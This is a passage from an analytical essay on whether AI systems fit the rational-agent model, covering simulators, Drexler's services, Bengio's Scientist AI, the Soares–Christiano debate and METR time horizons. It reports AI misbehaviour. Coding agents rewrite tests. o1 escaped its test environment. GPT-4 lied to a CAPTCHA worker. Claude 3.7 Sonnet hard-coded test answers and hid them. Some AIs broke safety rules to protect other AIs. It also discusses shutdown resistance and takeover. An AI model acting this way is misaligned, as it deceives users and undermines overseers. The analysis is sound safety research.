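A language model may well write a speech by a character with goals, but Bengio and colleagues argue that the model itself is not goal-directed, since training has only fitted it to the distribution of human writing. If the prompt states a goal, the output is a sample of what a person with that goal would presumably have written. A writer using the name janus popularised this idea in 2022 as the simulator account. It compares the network to a physics engine, which computes what happens next in a scene, and treats the characters as part of the scene.

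A language model can write a negotiation between a kidnapper who wants money and police who want the hostage back. Neither side's utility function can sensibly be called the network's, since the same parameters produced both. Each character lasts only as long as the text, which also serves as its memory. The rational-agent model may predict the kidnapper's next move quite well and still describe the network poorly.

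The difference matters for forecasting. A unitary agent keeps its goal when its circumstances change, but if the simulator account is right, a language model's goals come from the context, so a different opening line replaces them.

A language model that only simulates a blackmailer can still send real threats if it has access to a real email account. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation of human drives could explain why some AI systems have broken safety rules to protect other AIs, even though this did nothing for the goals their users had set. The view that a language model simulates characters also fits the pretrained network much better than the chatbot that developers make from it. Training to follow instructions and win human approval makes one character, the helpful assistant, appear almost every time, and Bengio and colleagues say that this training typically makes the system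 more goal-directed. Researchers would need to measure how stable that character's goals are.

### Recommenders and their feedback loops

A recommender system chooses which videos, products or posts to show someone. In a common design, a trained model estimates how likely the user is to click on each item and how long they will stay, and software sorts the items by a weighted mix of those estimates. Staff add rules, such as a ban on certain content. Each estimate is a prediction, and no part of the program has to plan.

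The company then records what users did and trains the next version on those records. Suppose it tests two versions on different groups of users and keeps whichever holds attention longer. If one version pushes people towards angry videos, and angry people watch more, the company will keep that version. After many rounds, the recommendations may be shaping people's tastes in whatever way keeps them watching, although nobody planned this and no component has it as a goal.

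Over a year, the recommender behaves roughly like a maximiser of viewing time, although no single call to it looks like the work of an agent. The rational-agent model describes this long-run behaviour fairly well, but it would mislead anyone who used it to predict that the recommender will hide from auditors. The company selects versions for how well they hold attention, and the program need not represent auditors at all. If the company instead uses reinforcement learning to maximise viewing over several months, the model fits better, because the system might then give up a click today to build a lasting habit.

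Drexler sees the same pressure on AI systems that give advice. He argues that when developers compete and measure success by demand, the most appealing advice will often be harmful, much as news stories that maximise attention are often false. The harm comes from what the company rewards, so someone looking for a hidden goal in the recommender could miss the cause.

### Game players and coding agents

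The rational-agent model fits best in games. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself. It scores a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A neural network estimates the expected score from each position, a search explores what might follow each move, and the program plays the move it rates best, which is very close to the textbook formula. AlphaZero also learned from its own experience, and Chai and Railton report that its play improved as the developers removed human input.

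AlphaZero does not act in an open world, and it can only make legal moves and consider positions on the board. Nearly any plan in chess goes better with more pieces and more room to move, so a strong player has reason to seek both. This is a small case of instrumental convergence, but it is confined to the game. Unlike Omohundro's imagined chess robot, AlphaZero has no reason to resist shutdown, because its search covers only board positions and no sequence of moves leads to shutdown or away from it. The system that comes closest to the rational-agent formula therefore supports none of the alarming predictions, because those depend on what the agent can represent and do as much as on how it chooses.

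A coding agent has a much less well-defined objective and a much larger environment. When a user asks it to fix a bug, the language model proposes a change, the surrounding software runs the tests, and the model tries something else if one fails. During this process, assuming that the agent is trying to get the tests to pass predicts its behaviour better than any practical description of the model's parameters. The same assumption also predicts some bad behaviour, such as rewriting the test instead of fixing the bug.

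An AI system's objective usually lasts only as long as its task. If a language model builds a feature and another user then asks it to delete that feature, it has no stake in the earlier request. Chai and Railton say that people mostly set the goals of today's AI agents, while the agents have some freedom to choose subgoals and plans. Those subgoals can still cause trouble, since an agent that needs a password to finish a job may go looking for one. The fact that objectives end with tasks is also less reassuring when tasks are long, because being switched off at any point during a year-long task would interfere with completing it.

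The other features fit loosely. The agent learns from error messages and its own notes, but its parameters normally stay fixed while it works. It may also share decisions with a user who approves each step, or with other agents that it gives parts of the job.

### How a large planning task divides

Drexler's argument would be weak if only small tasks fell outside the model, so he chose a hard case, a system that designs complex machines and structures. It would have to discuss what people want, explore possible designs, predict how they would perform and explain its proposals. Drexler points out that people worried about a dangerous agent emerging have pictured exactly this combination of modelling the world, planning and talking to people.

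If a town wants a footbridge, the classic approach is to give the whole job to one general agent, which would maximise a utility function over states of the world. Drexler splits the job into parts instead.

1. One component talks with the town's officials and turns their words and sketches into an informal description: room for bicycles, no pillars in the river.
2. Another turns that description into a technical specification with a span, a load and a budget, and goes back to the officials where something is unclear.
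3. A third generates candidate bridges, simulates each one and scores it against the specification.
4. A library stores useful designs so that later projects can build on them.
5. Separate AI services develop and upgrade all these components beforehand. Others screen the finished design and compare it with rivals before anyone builds it.

No component here has the task of improving itself or of maximising a utility function over states of the world. The third comes closest because it searches for the highest score, but it scores simulated bridges and outputs a list of designs. It can still go badly wrong, for instance by finding a bridge that scores well because of an error in the simulator. Engineers can address that failure with better simulators and physical tests, and they can look for it without assuming that the component has desires. Drexler also expects developers to select against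 components that stray from their tasks, since this wastes resources.

Drexler answers the objection that a single agent would be simpler by pointing out that an agent able to design bridges would have to do all the same tasks as the separate components, and that putting those tasks inside a black box would only hide them. Human engineers divide the work along similar lines. This does not prove that separate components would do the work as well as one system. Ngo's doubt about dividing an essay among services applies here too, since a good bridge designer may notice while calculating loads that the officials have asked for the wrong thing.

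The first component gives people advice, which creates a risk of manipulation. Drexler distinguishes two ways to optimise advice. Let $p$ be the chance that the client follows it and $v$ the value of the result if they do, with nothing gained if they don't. A system built to produce results maximises $p \times v$. Suppose an honest proposal is worth 10 and has a 50 per cent chance of acceptance, while a flattering one is worth 8 and has a 90 per cent chance. The expected values are 5 and 7.2, so the system offers the flattering proposal. A system built to give the best result assuming the client accepts maximises $v$ alone, so it offers the honest proposal. Manipulating the client to raise $p$ would not improve its score.

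The fix depends on a good estimate of $v$. If developers estimate $v$ only from clients who took the advice, the estimate will reflect only the kind of people who accept such advice. Even with a good estimate, a company could still choose to maximise sales.

The AI researcher Nate Soares imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer and might steal resources and kidnap test subjects to do it. Drexler answers that nobody carries out cancer research as one task. Different people model cells, run experiments, manage projects and treat patients, and the law requires human oversight of much of this work. Oversight is therefore part of the job, and AI services could support it by describing how a research plan would affect people. Drexler concludes that safe automation of research is feasible enough that unsafe automation can be seen mainly as the work of bad actors. That is optimistic,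 because a careless company with a tight deadline could also automate research unsafely.

### Scientist AI

The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio has proposed a system that would be very capable and would stay outside the rational-agent model on purpose. Bengio and colleagues call it Scientist AI. Their starting point is that an AI needs three things to pose the danger of humans losing control:

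- affordances, meaning the range of things it can do in the world;
- goal-directedness, meaning that it prefers some outcomes and is driven to bring them about;
- intelligence, meaning the ability to acquire knowledge and use it.

Bengio and colleagues argue that removing any one of intelligence, goals or affordances (means of acting on the world) from an AI system would prevent most ways of losing control of it. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be brilliant but has no affordances. The proposed Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals and almost no affordances beyond stating probabilities. Bengio and colleagues restrict both goals and affordances as a precaution, because agency comes in degrees.

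The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories of cause and effect that would explain the available observations, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is. The inference machine keeps no memory between questions. LawZero, the non-profit organisation that Bengio founded in 2025 to build the system, gives an example in *The Case for Scientist AI*. The predictor receives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns a probability of 0.05.

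A language model also returns probabilities, but they concern which words come next. Two changes to training are supposed to make Scientist AI estimate what is true. The first, contextualisation, treats measurements, proofs and the results of running programs as facts. It treats nearly everything else as a record that a certain person made a certain statement, and the predictor has to estimate whether the statement is true. A story in which a robot begs for its life is then evidence about what people write, and the predictor is not trained to continue it.

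The second change is consequence-invariant training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires that training depend only on a fixed set of data. Developers may not reward a version of the predictor, or choose it over another, because of what happened after people used its predictions. This rules out the feedback loop through which a recommender learns to shape its users.

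An honest predictor could still help someone make a poison, so LawZero adds a guardrail that uses the same predictor to check whether an answer is safe to release. Suppose a user asks whether a certain procedure would yield a deadly toxin, and the predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance. Before releasing that figure, the software uses the predictor to estimate the probability of serious harm if the user sees it and if the user does not. If the first estimate is 30 per cent and the second is much lower, the added risk is far too high, and the software withholds the figure.

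### From predicting to acting

The main objection to using Scientist AI and other predictors as counterexamples is that prediction doesn't stay separate from agency. A predictor can describe agents, people can build it into a system that acts on its predictions, and its forecasts can change the events they predict.

To forecast what a fraudster will do, a system has to represent the fraudster's plans. Bengio and colleagues answer that forecasting a plan differs from choosing outputs to carry it out. This is surely right in principle, but it may be hard to tell from outside which of the two a network is doing. They accept that a hidden process inside the predictor could conceivably steer its answers while its explanations remained coherent. To cause serious harm, they argue, such a process would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and training would penalise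 those errors and never reward their effects.

The loop is easy to build, since a program only has to ask the predictor what an expert would do next to reach some goal, carry out the answer, add the result to the question and ask again. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues warned that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent this way, even by accident. The loop supplies the objective, persistence and action that the predictor lacked, so the rational-agent model may fit the combination well. The predictor on its own is still a fixed function. Keeping the two separate helps with safety to the extent that people can inspect, limit or switch off the loop, and LawZero wants any agency to be in visible code of this kind. In an example from *AI Safety*, a program that acts proposes installing a software patch, and the predictor forecasts the likely consequences. But anyone who obtains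 the predictor without the guardrail can write a different loop.

A subtler difficulty is that a predictor can influence the outcome it forecasts. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who wants to forecast the World Cup accurately, and who can do so by predicting a loss and then playing badly. Even a predictor with no such motive can affect the outcome if people react to its forecasts. For example, depositors might stay calm if it published a 5 per cent chance that their bank will fail, but rush to withdraw their money if it published 90 per cent. Each figure would be accurate if published, so accuracy cannot determine which one to publish.

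In the 2026 design, the predictor is never rewarded for either result, and the software around it chooses between such forecasts by explicit rules that people can audit. That is still a choice about what happens to the bank. Another option, suggested in the 2025 paper, is to ask what would happen if the predictor did not exist or had no effect on the world. This removes the influence, but the forecast then describes a world in which nobody read it. Selection also happens outside training, because customers and funders will decide which predictors survive and will judge them partly by results.

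Bengio and colleagues back the design with a theorem. They call a predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, it would make some specified harm more likely than a set threshold allows. The theorem limits the chance that training produces one:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \leq C \times R$$

Before training makes some predictors more likely than others, all possible predictors can be grouped by how far they fall short of the training objective. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any of these groups, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

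The result depends on how small $R$ and $C$ are. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors, and that $C$ is small because nothing in training rewards harm. These are plausibility arguments, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions. The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or any agent that somebody builds on top of the predictor. The paper also states what contextualisation has to achieve but gives no finished procedure for it. This is a large gap because the approach relies on sorting a vast body of writing correctly.

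LawZero has raised money but has not yet demonstrated a working product. In July, Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had about 40 staff and had not decided what its eventual product would be. That month LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA, and in September it announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, published in November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems. The short-term plan in the 2025 paper was to make such a guardrail by further training an existing frontier model. That model would already have learned by imitating people, and probably by reinforcement too, which are the two sources of unintended goals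 that Scientist AI is meant to avoid.

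## The argument that capable systems will become agents anyway

A defender of the rational-agent model can accept that translators, recommenders and Bengio's proposed predictor fall outside it, and still use it to forecast advanced AI. For that purpose, the model only has to cover the most capable systems, or the ones people rely on most, since those would do the most damage if they went wrong. The AI researcher Nate Soares argues that difficult tasks push systems towards agency, while the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that the pressure comes from customers and competitors.

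### Long tasks and wanting

By 2023 some people were saying that language models had turned out not to want anything much, and were asking when those who had predicted agents would change their minds. Soares replied that the same models were also bad at long tasks, such as a new kind of large engineering project or a series of novels full of foreshadowing. He thought these were more or less the same fact. His argument goes roughly like this:

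1. To succeed at a long task, a system has to steer a complicated world into an outcome that would otherwise be unlikely.
2. The world is full of surprises, so nobody can write the whole plan in advance. A plan for ten biology experiments with two possible results each would need instructions for 1,024 combinations of results, and real projects have far more branches than that.
3. The system therefore has to notice when something has gone wrong, work out why, and find another way to the same target. If every obstacle sent it off after a different target, it would rarely reach the one it started with.
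4. From the outside, such a system brings about a particular outcome from many starting points and in spite of many obstacles. Soares calls this "wanting" in the behaviourist sense. It is what other writers call being goal-directed.

He makes no claim about feelings. He borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to talk about its goals, whatever was going on inside it.

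Omohundro reached a similar conclusion by arguing that inconsistent preferences cause waste. Soares does not need that step, because a system could have quite muddled preferences overall and still pursue one target persistently enough to finish a long job.

Soares admits that the connection between long tasks and this kind of wanting is close to a tautology. If wanting just means getting to a target past obstacles, then any system that does this wants things. His more alarming claim, for which he says he offers even less argument, is that the target need not be the one developers trained the system to pursue or the one a user asked for. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans ended up wanting good meals and the admiration of their friends, and later they invented birth control. An AI might likewise acquire a mix of aims that merely went along with success in training.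 If it became good at removing obstacles in general, those obstacles would include a person trying to switch it off.

### Systems that answer questions about plans

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop the training of language models on human preferences, doubted that the first claim supports the second. A system that is very good at answering the question "Which action would do most to bring about X?" need not want X, because it will answer just as well about Y. Nor does it need to want X to deal with surprises, because its user can describe the new situation and ask again.

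A hospital manager could run a two-year building project by describing its state to a capable system each Monday and asking for the best next step. The project stays on course through strikes and late deliveries. If the manager decides in the second year to build a car park instead, the system plans the car park.

Christiano objected that Soares uses "want" in two senses. In one sense, any AI that completes a long task by definition wanted to complete it. In the other, an AI that wants something will undermine tests and safety measures to get it. Arguments about AI risk require the second sense, because they depend on people being unable to choose or check what the AI wants. If a want comes from the prompt, people can change it by writing a different prompt.

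Defenders of Soares answered that although the planner may have no goals, the planner plus the software that keeps consulting it and carries out its answers could be goal-directed in a worrying way. As tasks become harder, the operator has reason to let that software handle more obstacles by itself. They are right, and a user could turn Bengio's Scientist AI into an agent in the same way. But they also concede something to Christiano, because the goal of such a system is written in a request that people can read. This holds only if the planner has no aims of its own, and some of Soares's defenders doubt that a system could answer hard enough questions without acquiring any.

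Another participant in the discussion wondered whether a system that wants something must also protect that want. In a healthy economy, someone starts a business selling apple pies when it is profitable and closes it when it isn't, without anyone fighting to preserve the goal of making apple pies. Many human wants seem to come and go like this. The obvious reply is that the baker still wants an income after the business closes. Still, the example shows that a system can pursue an aim competently for months and then give it up easily.

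One commenter turned the disagreement into a forecast. They gave a 70 per cent chance that, by 1 December 2025, AIs would write novels that won at least half of blind comparisons with novels picked at random from an American bookshop. They were 85 per cent confident that, if this happened, AIs basically as tool-like as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the forecast was made, could do it. They expected any agency to come mostly from the surrounding software. But they could not say how to measure "tool-like", and another participant thought that doing so would take real scientific progress.

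### Why buyers might prefer agents

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* answers a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky described two kinds of program, tools and agents. Both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, but a tool shows the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky observed that programmers can separate the calculation from the action in nearly all existing software, so they can choose to build a tool. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route but doesn't drive the car.

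Gwern's economic objection is that the person is slow. If a human accounts for a share $h$ of the time that a process takes, and the machine's part becomes $s$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + \frac{1-h}{s}}$$

If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading system takes to make each decision, making the program ten times faster makes the whole process only 1.8 times faster, and even an infinitely fast program would only double the speed. A rival who removes the supervisor has no such limit. As programs get faster, supervision slows a firm down more relative to such rivals, so at some point the firm may prefer an autonomous system that is worse in other ways.

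People can also become a source of mistakes. In "advanced chess", where humans compete with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose among moves that several programs suggested. Gwern reports that by about 2007, human errors, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people now mostly help by preparing openings.

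This argument rests on what users want. Someone who asks for directions, for example, wants to arrive, and would often rather have a self-driving car. Regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but Gwern expects the demand for them to remain.

A second objection is that agents can be more intelligent than tools. An agent can match a tool by only answering questions, and it can do better where acting would help. The best agent is therefore at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when to act. Gwern adds that making choices improves learning and reasoning. For example, a medical trial that stops as soon as the answer is clear can need far fewer patients than one with a fixed number, and a neural network works better if it can concentrate its computation on the parts of the input that matter.

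This second objection uses the word "agent" very broadly. A translation network that gives more weight to certain words is making choices in Gwern's sense, but it is still a fixed function with no aims between calls. The examples show that selecting data, computation and experiments is useful, but not that having a lasting goal in the world is. One critic of Gwern expects specialisation instead, with huge predictive models trained on fixed data doing most of the intellectual work for whatever agents people build on top.

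The economic objection is better as a forecast because it requires only demand for agents, which already exists. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Google as promoting agents in 2025. But customers want software that completes the tasks they assign without supervision. A travel agent program that books a different holiday for reasons of its own is a bad product. Competition therefore favours autonomy but discourages independent goals that customers can see. It offers much less protection against goals that show up only in situations no customer has tried.

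A tool could also become an agent without anyone intending to build one. An earlier forum post, *Tools want to become agents*, describes a hypothetical case in which someone asks a planning tool for the best plan its owner could realistically carry out. The plan should make good use of the owner's resources, and the most powerful of those may be the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let the AI run things. The owner would still have to accept the plan, and a developer could exclude plans of this type, but only if the developer had thought of the possibility.

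### Building an agent out of services

Drexler's pool of bounded services faces the same pressures. Ngo argues in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that powerful services are hard to make safe, while weak ones are hard to combine into a competitive system.

Narrow programs may still need something like an agent to coordinate them. A program that only checks the load on a bridge is easy to test. But if a thousand such programs are to handle any new task, something has to decide which to use, in what order, and what to do when their results conflict. Ngo calls this an overseer. It would need to understand the world broadly and follow complex plans through to the end, so it would start to resemble the agent that the design was meant to avoid. He expects Drexler to reply that the overseer would itself consist of bounded services, which would leave them disagreeing about how well that would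 work.

Ngo also notes that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, merging them saves effort. He expects firms to remove people from the process. When a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on another AI's execution of it, the firm has little reason to keep the executive. It may then merge the two AIs and give them an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous.

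Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized Drexler's report in detail, thought people could stay involved with little effort, much as a driver follows Google Maps but checks that the road isn't closed. Ngo answered that the AI would then be like today's chief executives and the humans like a board of directors. A board can dismiss an executive, but it knows far less about what is going on.

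Ngo argues that safety researchers should probably concentrate on agents even if services come first, since someone will eventually build agents. A large risk is usually easier to reduce by a given amount than a small one. Cutting a 50 per cent risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, whereas cutting a 5 per cent risk by nine-tenths removes only four and a half. He is less confident of this argument than of his other points, and the argument depends on his belief that agents are the larger risk.

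Drexler's report describes a period in which people could use very capable services to build up defences before any unified agent appears. Wei Dai, another longtime writer on AI safety, asked why there would be such a period, and what would stop someone from connecting a planning service to one that carries out plans, giving the pair internet access, and having an agent almost at once. Somebody who hoped to seize power before the defences were ready would have a strong reason to try.

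Shah at first defended Drexler by arguing that if a planner thinks for an hour and a program executes the next step, the combined system would not seek resources or try to preserve itself in the way Bostrom and Omohundro describe. Dai replied that a plan to cure cancer could include deceiving anyone likely to interfere, even if the planner had worked on it only briefly. Shah conceded that the dangerous subgoals would then be in the plan instead of in the planner. Shah still thought this made them easier to deal with, because people can read a plan and reject it, but could not say exactly why. Dai was imagining someone in a hurry who had removed that human review.

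Drexler replies that unified agents offer no compelling value. If services can perform any task and also develop new services, he sees no practical reason to take on the harder and riskier work of building a single agent that modifies itself. He thinks a single agent seems simpler only because its workings are hidden, and that whatever mechanism coordinates its abilities could coordinate separate services too. He also expects little benefit from merging all abilities into one agent, since organic chemistry, ancient Greek and traffic planning have little to do with one another.

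This is a reasonable answer to someone who wants a bridge designed. It is a weak answer to Dai's hurried power-seeker, and it became weaker in 2023, when Drexler conceded in a review that general agents looked easier to build than he had thought. It also assumes that separate services would perform about as well as a unified system. Shah doubted that they would on any particular task, given enough data and computing power, but expected modular systems to cope better with unfamiliar conditions. Two years later, Shah expected that assemblies of parts would handle the most complex tasks AI could do at any given time. As integrated systems improved, they would take over those tasks, and the assemblies would move on to harder ones.

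### What time horizons measure

Much of this was speculation when people wrote it. Since then AI systems have become far better at long tasks. The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR records how long skilled professionals take on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has an AI model attempt each task several times. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 per cent.

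METR gives a time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, which it added to its chart in August 2025. By May 2026 it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The original measurements showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*. The November update added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

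METR stresses that a 16-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long a model works alone. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. But the tasks do resemble those in Soares's argument. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are easy to divide, so they count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

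ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 16 hours could be anywhere from about 7 to 37 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AIs to compare how long tasks take humans with how difficult they are for AI. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The recent gains are all above 30 minutes, where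 longer tasks are harder for AI.

A larger reservation is that METR's standard tasks are self-contained and have clear tests of success. The November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations for METR, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam finds a similar gap in ordinary work by comparing the horizons that forecasters extrapolate from METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

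These gaps fit the first half of Soares's argument rather well. He expected trouble where the world is messy and full of surprises, and models do still have more trouble there. But a simpler explanation fits too. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, so developers have trained models most heavily on those.

### One agent or many

If a single agent can work through a task that takes a person many hours, the case for dividing work among services looks weaker. Yet developers have used teams of agents for some of the largest projects. In January the software company Cursor announced that hundreds of agents had built a web browser in a week of continuous work with no human help. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, describes how the agents were divided into planners, workers and judges, and handled millions of lines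 of code, with additional software to keep them from interfering with one another. Cursor's chief executive said that the browser "kind of works", and one of the company's engineers would not yet give up Chrome for it. The project was buggy, incomplete and expensive.

Both sides can cite the browser as evidence. A compound system with separate roles built it, as Drexler would expect, and no single agent had to work on the project from beginning to end. But the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a general model, and were specialised mainly by their instructions, which fits Ngo's point that most tasks draw on the same faculties. The planners also did something like the work of Ngo's overseer. The system as a whole kept returning to one target for a week, which makes it goal-directed in Soares's sense, regardless of where one locates the goal.

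The project does not show that a team is better than a single agent, since Goldman reports no run in which one agent attempted the same browser. The job was also unusually well defined, because existing browsers already show in great detail what a browser should do. Ajeya Cotra of METR, in *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, groups it with a C compiler and the conversion of a giant game. Such tasks would take a person working alone weeks or months, and the agents did better on them than their measured time horizons suggested.

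A theoretical case for dividing the work comes from Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a conference paper that compares one large model with a set of specialists and a router that sends each input to the right one. They argue that a single model trained on very different tasks has to settle for parameters that are best for none of them. They also compare how fast errors shrink as training data grow. Let $N$ be the number of training examples, $K$ the number of specialists, $D$ the number of dimensions of the whole problem and $d$ the number of dimensions of the hardest specialist task. Leaving out constants, they find:

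$$\frac{\text{error of specialists}}{\text{error of single model}} \approx K \cdot N^{\frac{1}{D}-\frac{1}{d}}$$

If $d$ is smaller than $D$, the exponent is negative, and the specialists outperform the single model given enough data. For example, with ten specialists, $D = 20$ and $d = 5$, a million examples give a ratio of about 1.3, so the single model still performs slightly better. With ten billion examples, the ratio falls to about 0.3.

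The result assumes that somebody has divided the tasks perfectly and that the router makes almost no mistakes, which is what Ngo doubts. It also assumes that the single model finds no structure in the data on its own, although large neural networks succeed largely because they find such structure. Liao and colleagues call their system "agentic AI", but a router with specialists is closer to Drexler's pool of services than to anything Soares worries about.

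Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that adding agents to a team mostly makes it faster. Larger teams finish many problems sooner, but the gains in success on harder problems shrink very quickly as the team grows and may stop altogether. Naam extends the curves from experiments to a billion agents and finds gains orders of magnitude smaller than those in models of runaway AI progress. He admits that the experimental data are thin, and extending a curve that far would be risky even with good data. The essay's introduction mentions a prominent case that points the other way, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, which many people credit to a large swarm of agents.

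If Naam is right, ability on the hardest problems must come mainly from better individual models. That strengthens the half of Ngo's dilemma about weak services. It is weaker evidence against Drexler, because copies of one model tend to share blind spots, whereas Drexler's services would differ in training and purpose. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, by contrast, expect general AI to arrive through societies of agents that can do more than any one model. Shah's moving frontier fits the present mixture best. Single agents now do many jobs that would once have needed an assembly, and developers use assemblies for projects still too large for one agent.

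### Acting for a long time and having goals of one's own

The evidence leaves little doubt that AI products can act over long periods. The first half of Gwern's forecast has come true, and so has the part of Soares's argument that links long tasks to persistence in the face of obstacles. But a time horizon is almost no evidence of whether these products pursue goals of their own. METR tests a model together with software that gives it tools and keeps it running, so the result applies to the combination. Soares's defenders and Christiano disagreed about this same arrangement, but both would expect it to score highly.

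For the same reason, the horizons do not settle the commenter's 85 per cent prediction. Nobody had agreed what would count as tool-like, and the prediction concerned novels, while METR mostly tests software. The commenter was right that systems could do much longer tasks with the help of a loop that prompts a model to plan, act and review, but someone on Soares's side can reply that today's agents, which overcome obstacles for hours, are less tool-like than GPT-4.

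*Aren't AIs just tools?* offers anecdotes of systems overcoming obstacles in ways that nobody had suggested. OpenAI's o1 model got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, so it falsely told a human worker that it had a visual impairment. Both systems were pursuing tasks that their testers had set. The anecdotes are good evidence that an assigned goal can lead to unwelcome subgoals, but they do little to show that either system had a goal of its own.

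Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers directly instead of solving the problem, and some users said it then hid this code in other files. Those users had asked for working software, so the system was pursuing something other than their request, probably because its training rewarded passing tests. This is a small example of Soares's second claim, since passing tests was a correlate of what the developers wanted, but it is still far from an aim that lasts from one task to the next.

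A more direct test would be to change the request halfway through a long task. If the system drops the old target and works just as hard on the new one, the target came from the request, and Christiano's description fits. If it keeps working towards the old target, or quietly pursues some third aim under both requests, Soares's fits better. This test matters more as time horizons lengthen, because a system that can get past a week's worth of obstacles could do more harm if it kept going after someone told it to stop.

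## Proposals to widen the model instead of replacing it

Drexler wants a different model for many capable systems, while Soares expects the most capable ones to eventually fit the old model. Other researchers keep the idea of an agent but drop the requirements that no real system could satisfy. Some revise the model's account of an agent's internal structure, and others treat a group of AI systems, rather than a single system, as the agent. If either change works well enough, Drexler's objection can be met with a better theory of agents rather than a different kind of theory. A fair test is whether the revised model helps us understand the translation program, the pretrained language model and the pool of services.

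### Limited computation

The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon made the oldest of these proposals. An expected-utility maximiser compares every action open to it. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) replaced that comparison with a search that stops at the first acceptable option. In one of Simon's examples, a person selling a house sets an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it. The seller raises the price if good offers come easily and lowers it if none come. Simon later called this kind of search satisficing. His wider idea, that people choose sensibly within the limits of their knowledge and computing power, is known as bounded rationality.

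Satisficing changes the safety argument less than one might hope. A system that needs only a good enough result has no reason to maximize utility, so it might stop before it has gathered every resource within reach. But under Simon's rule, the system accepts any plan that meets its threshold. A drastic plan can meet it as well as a mild one, and the system will take the drastic plan if its search finds that one first.

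Stuart Russell, co-author of the AI textbook, and Devika Subramanian brought optimisation back at a different level in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They asked for the best program that a given machine can run, where the classical model asks for the best action:

$$l^{*} = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, E, U)$$

Here $L_M$ is the set of programs that run on machine $M$, and $V$ is the expected utility, measured by $U$, of the machine's behaviour in environment $E$ when it runs program $l$. One of their examples is a mail-sorting machine with a letter passing its camera every second. A careful program reads 99 per cent of addresses correctly but needs three seconds for each, so it reads only every third letter and sorts 33 per cent of the post correctly. A crude program reads 90 per cent correctly in half a second each, so it sorts 90 per cent of the post correctly. The crude program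 is better on this machine, although the careful one would be better if there were no time limit.

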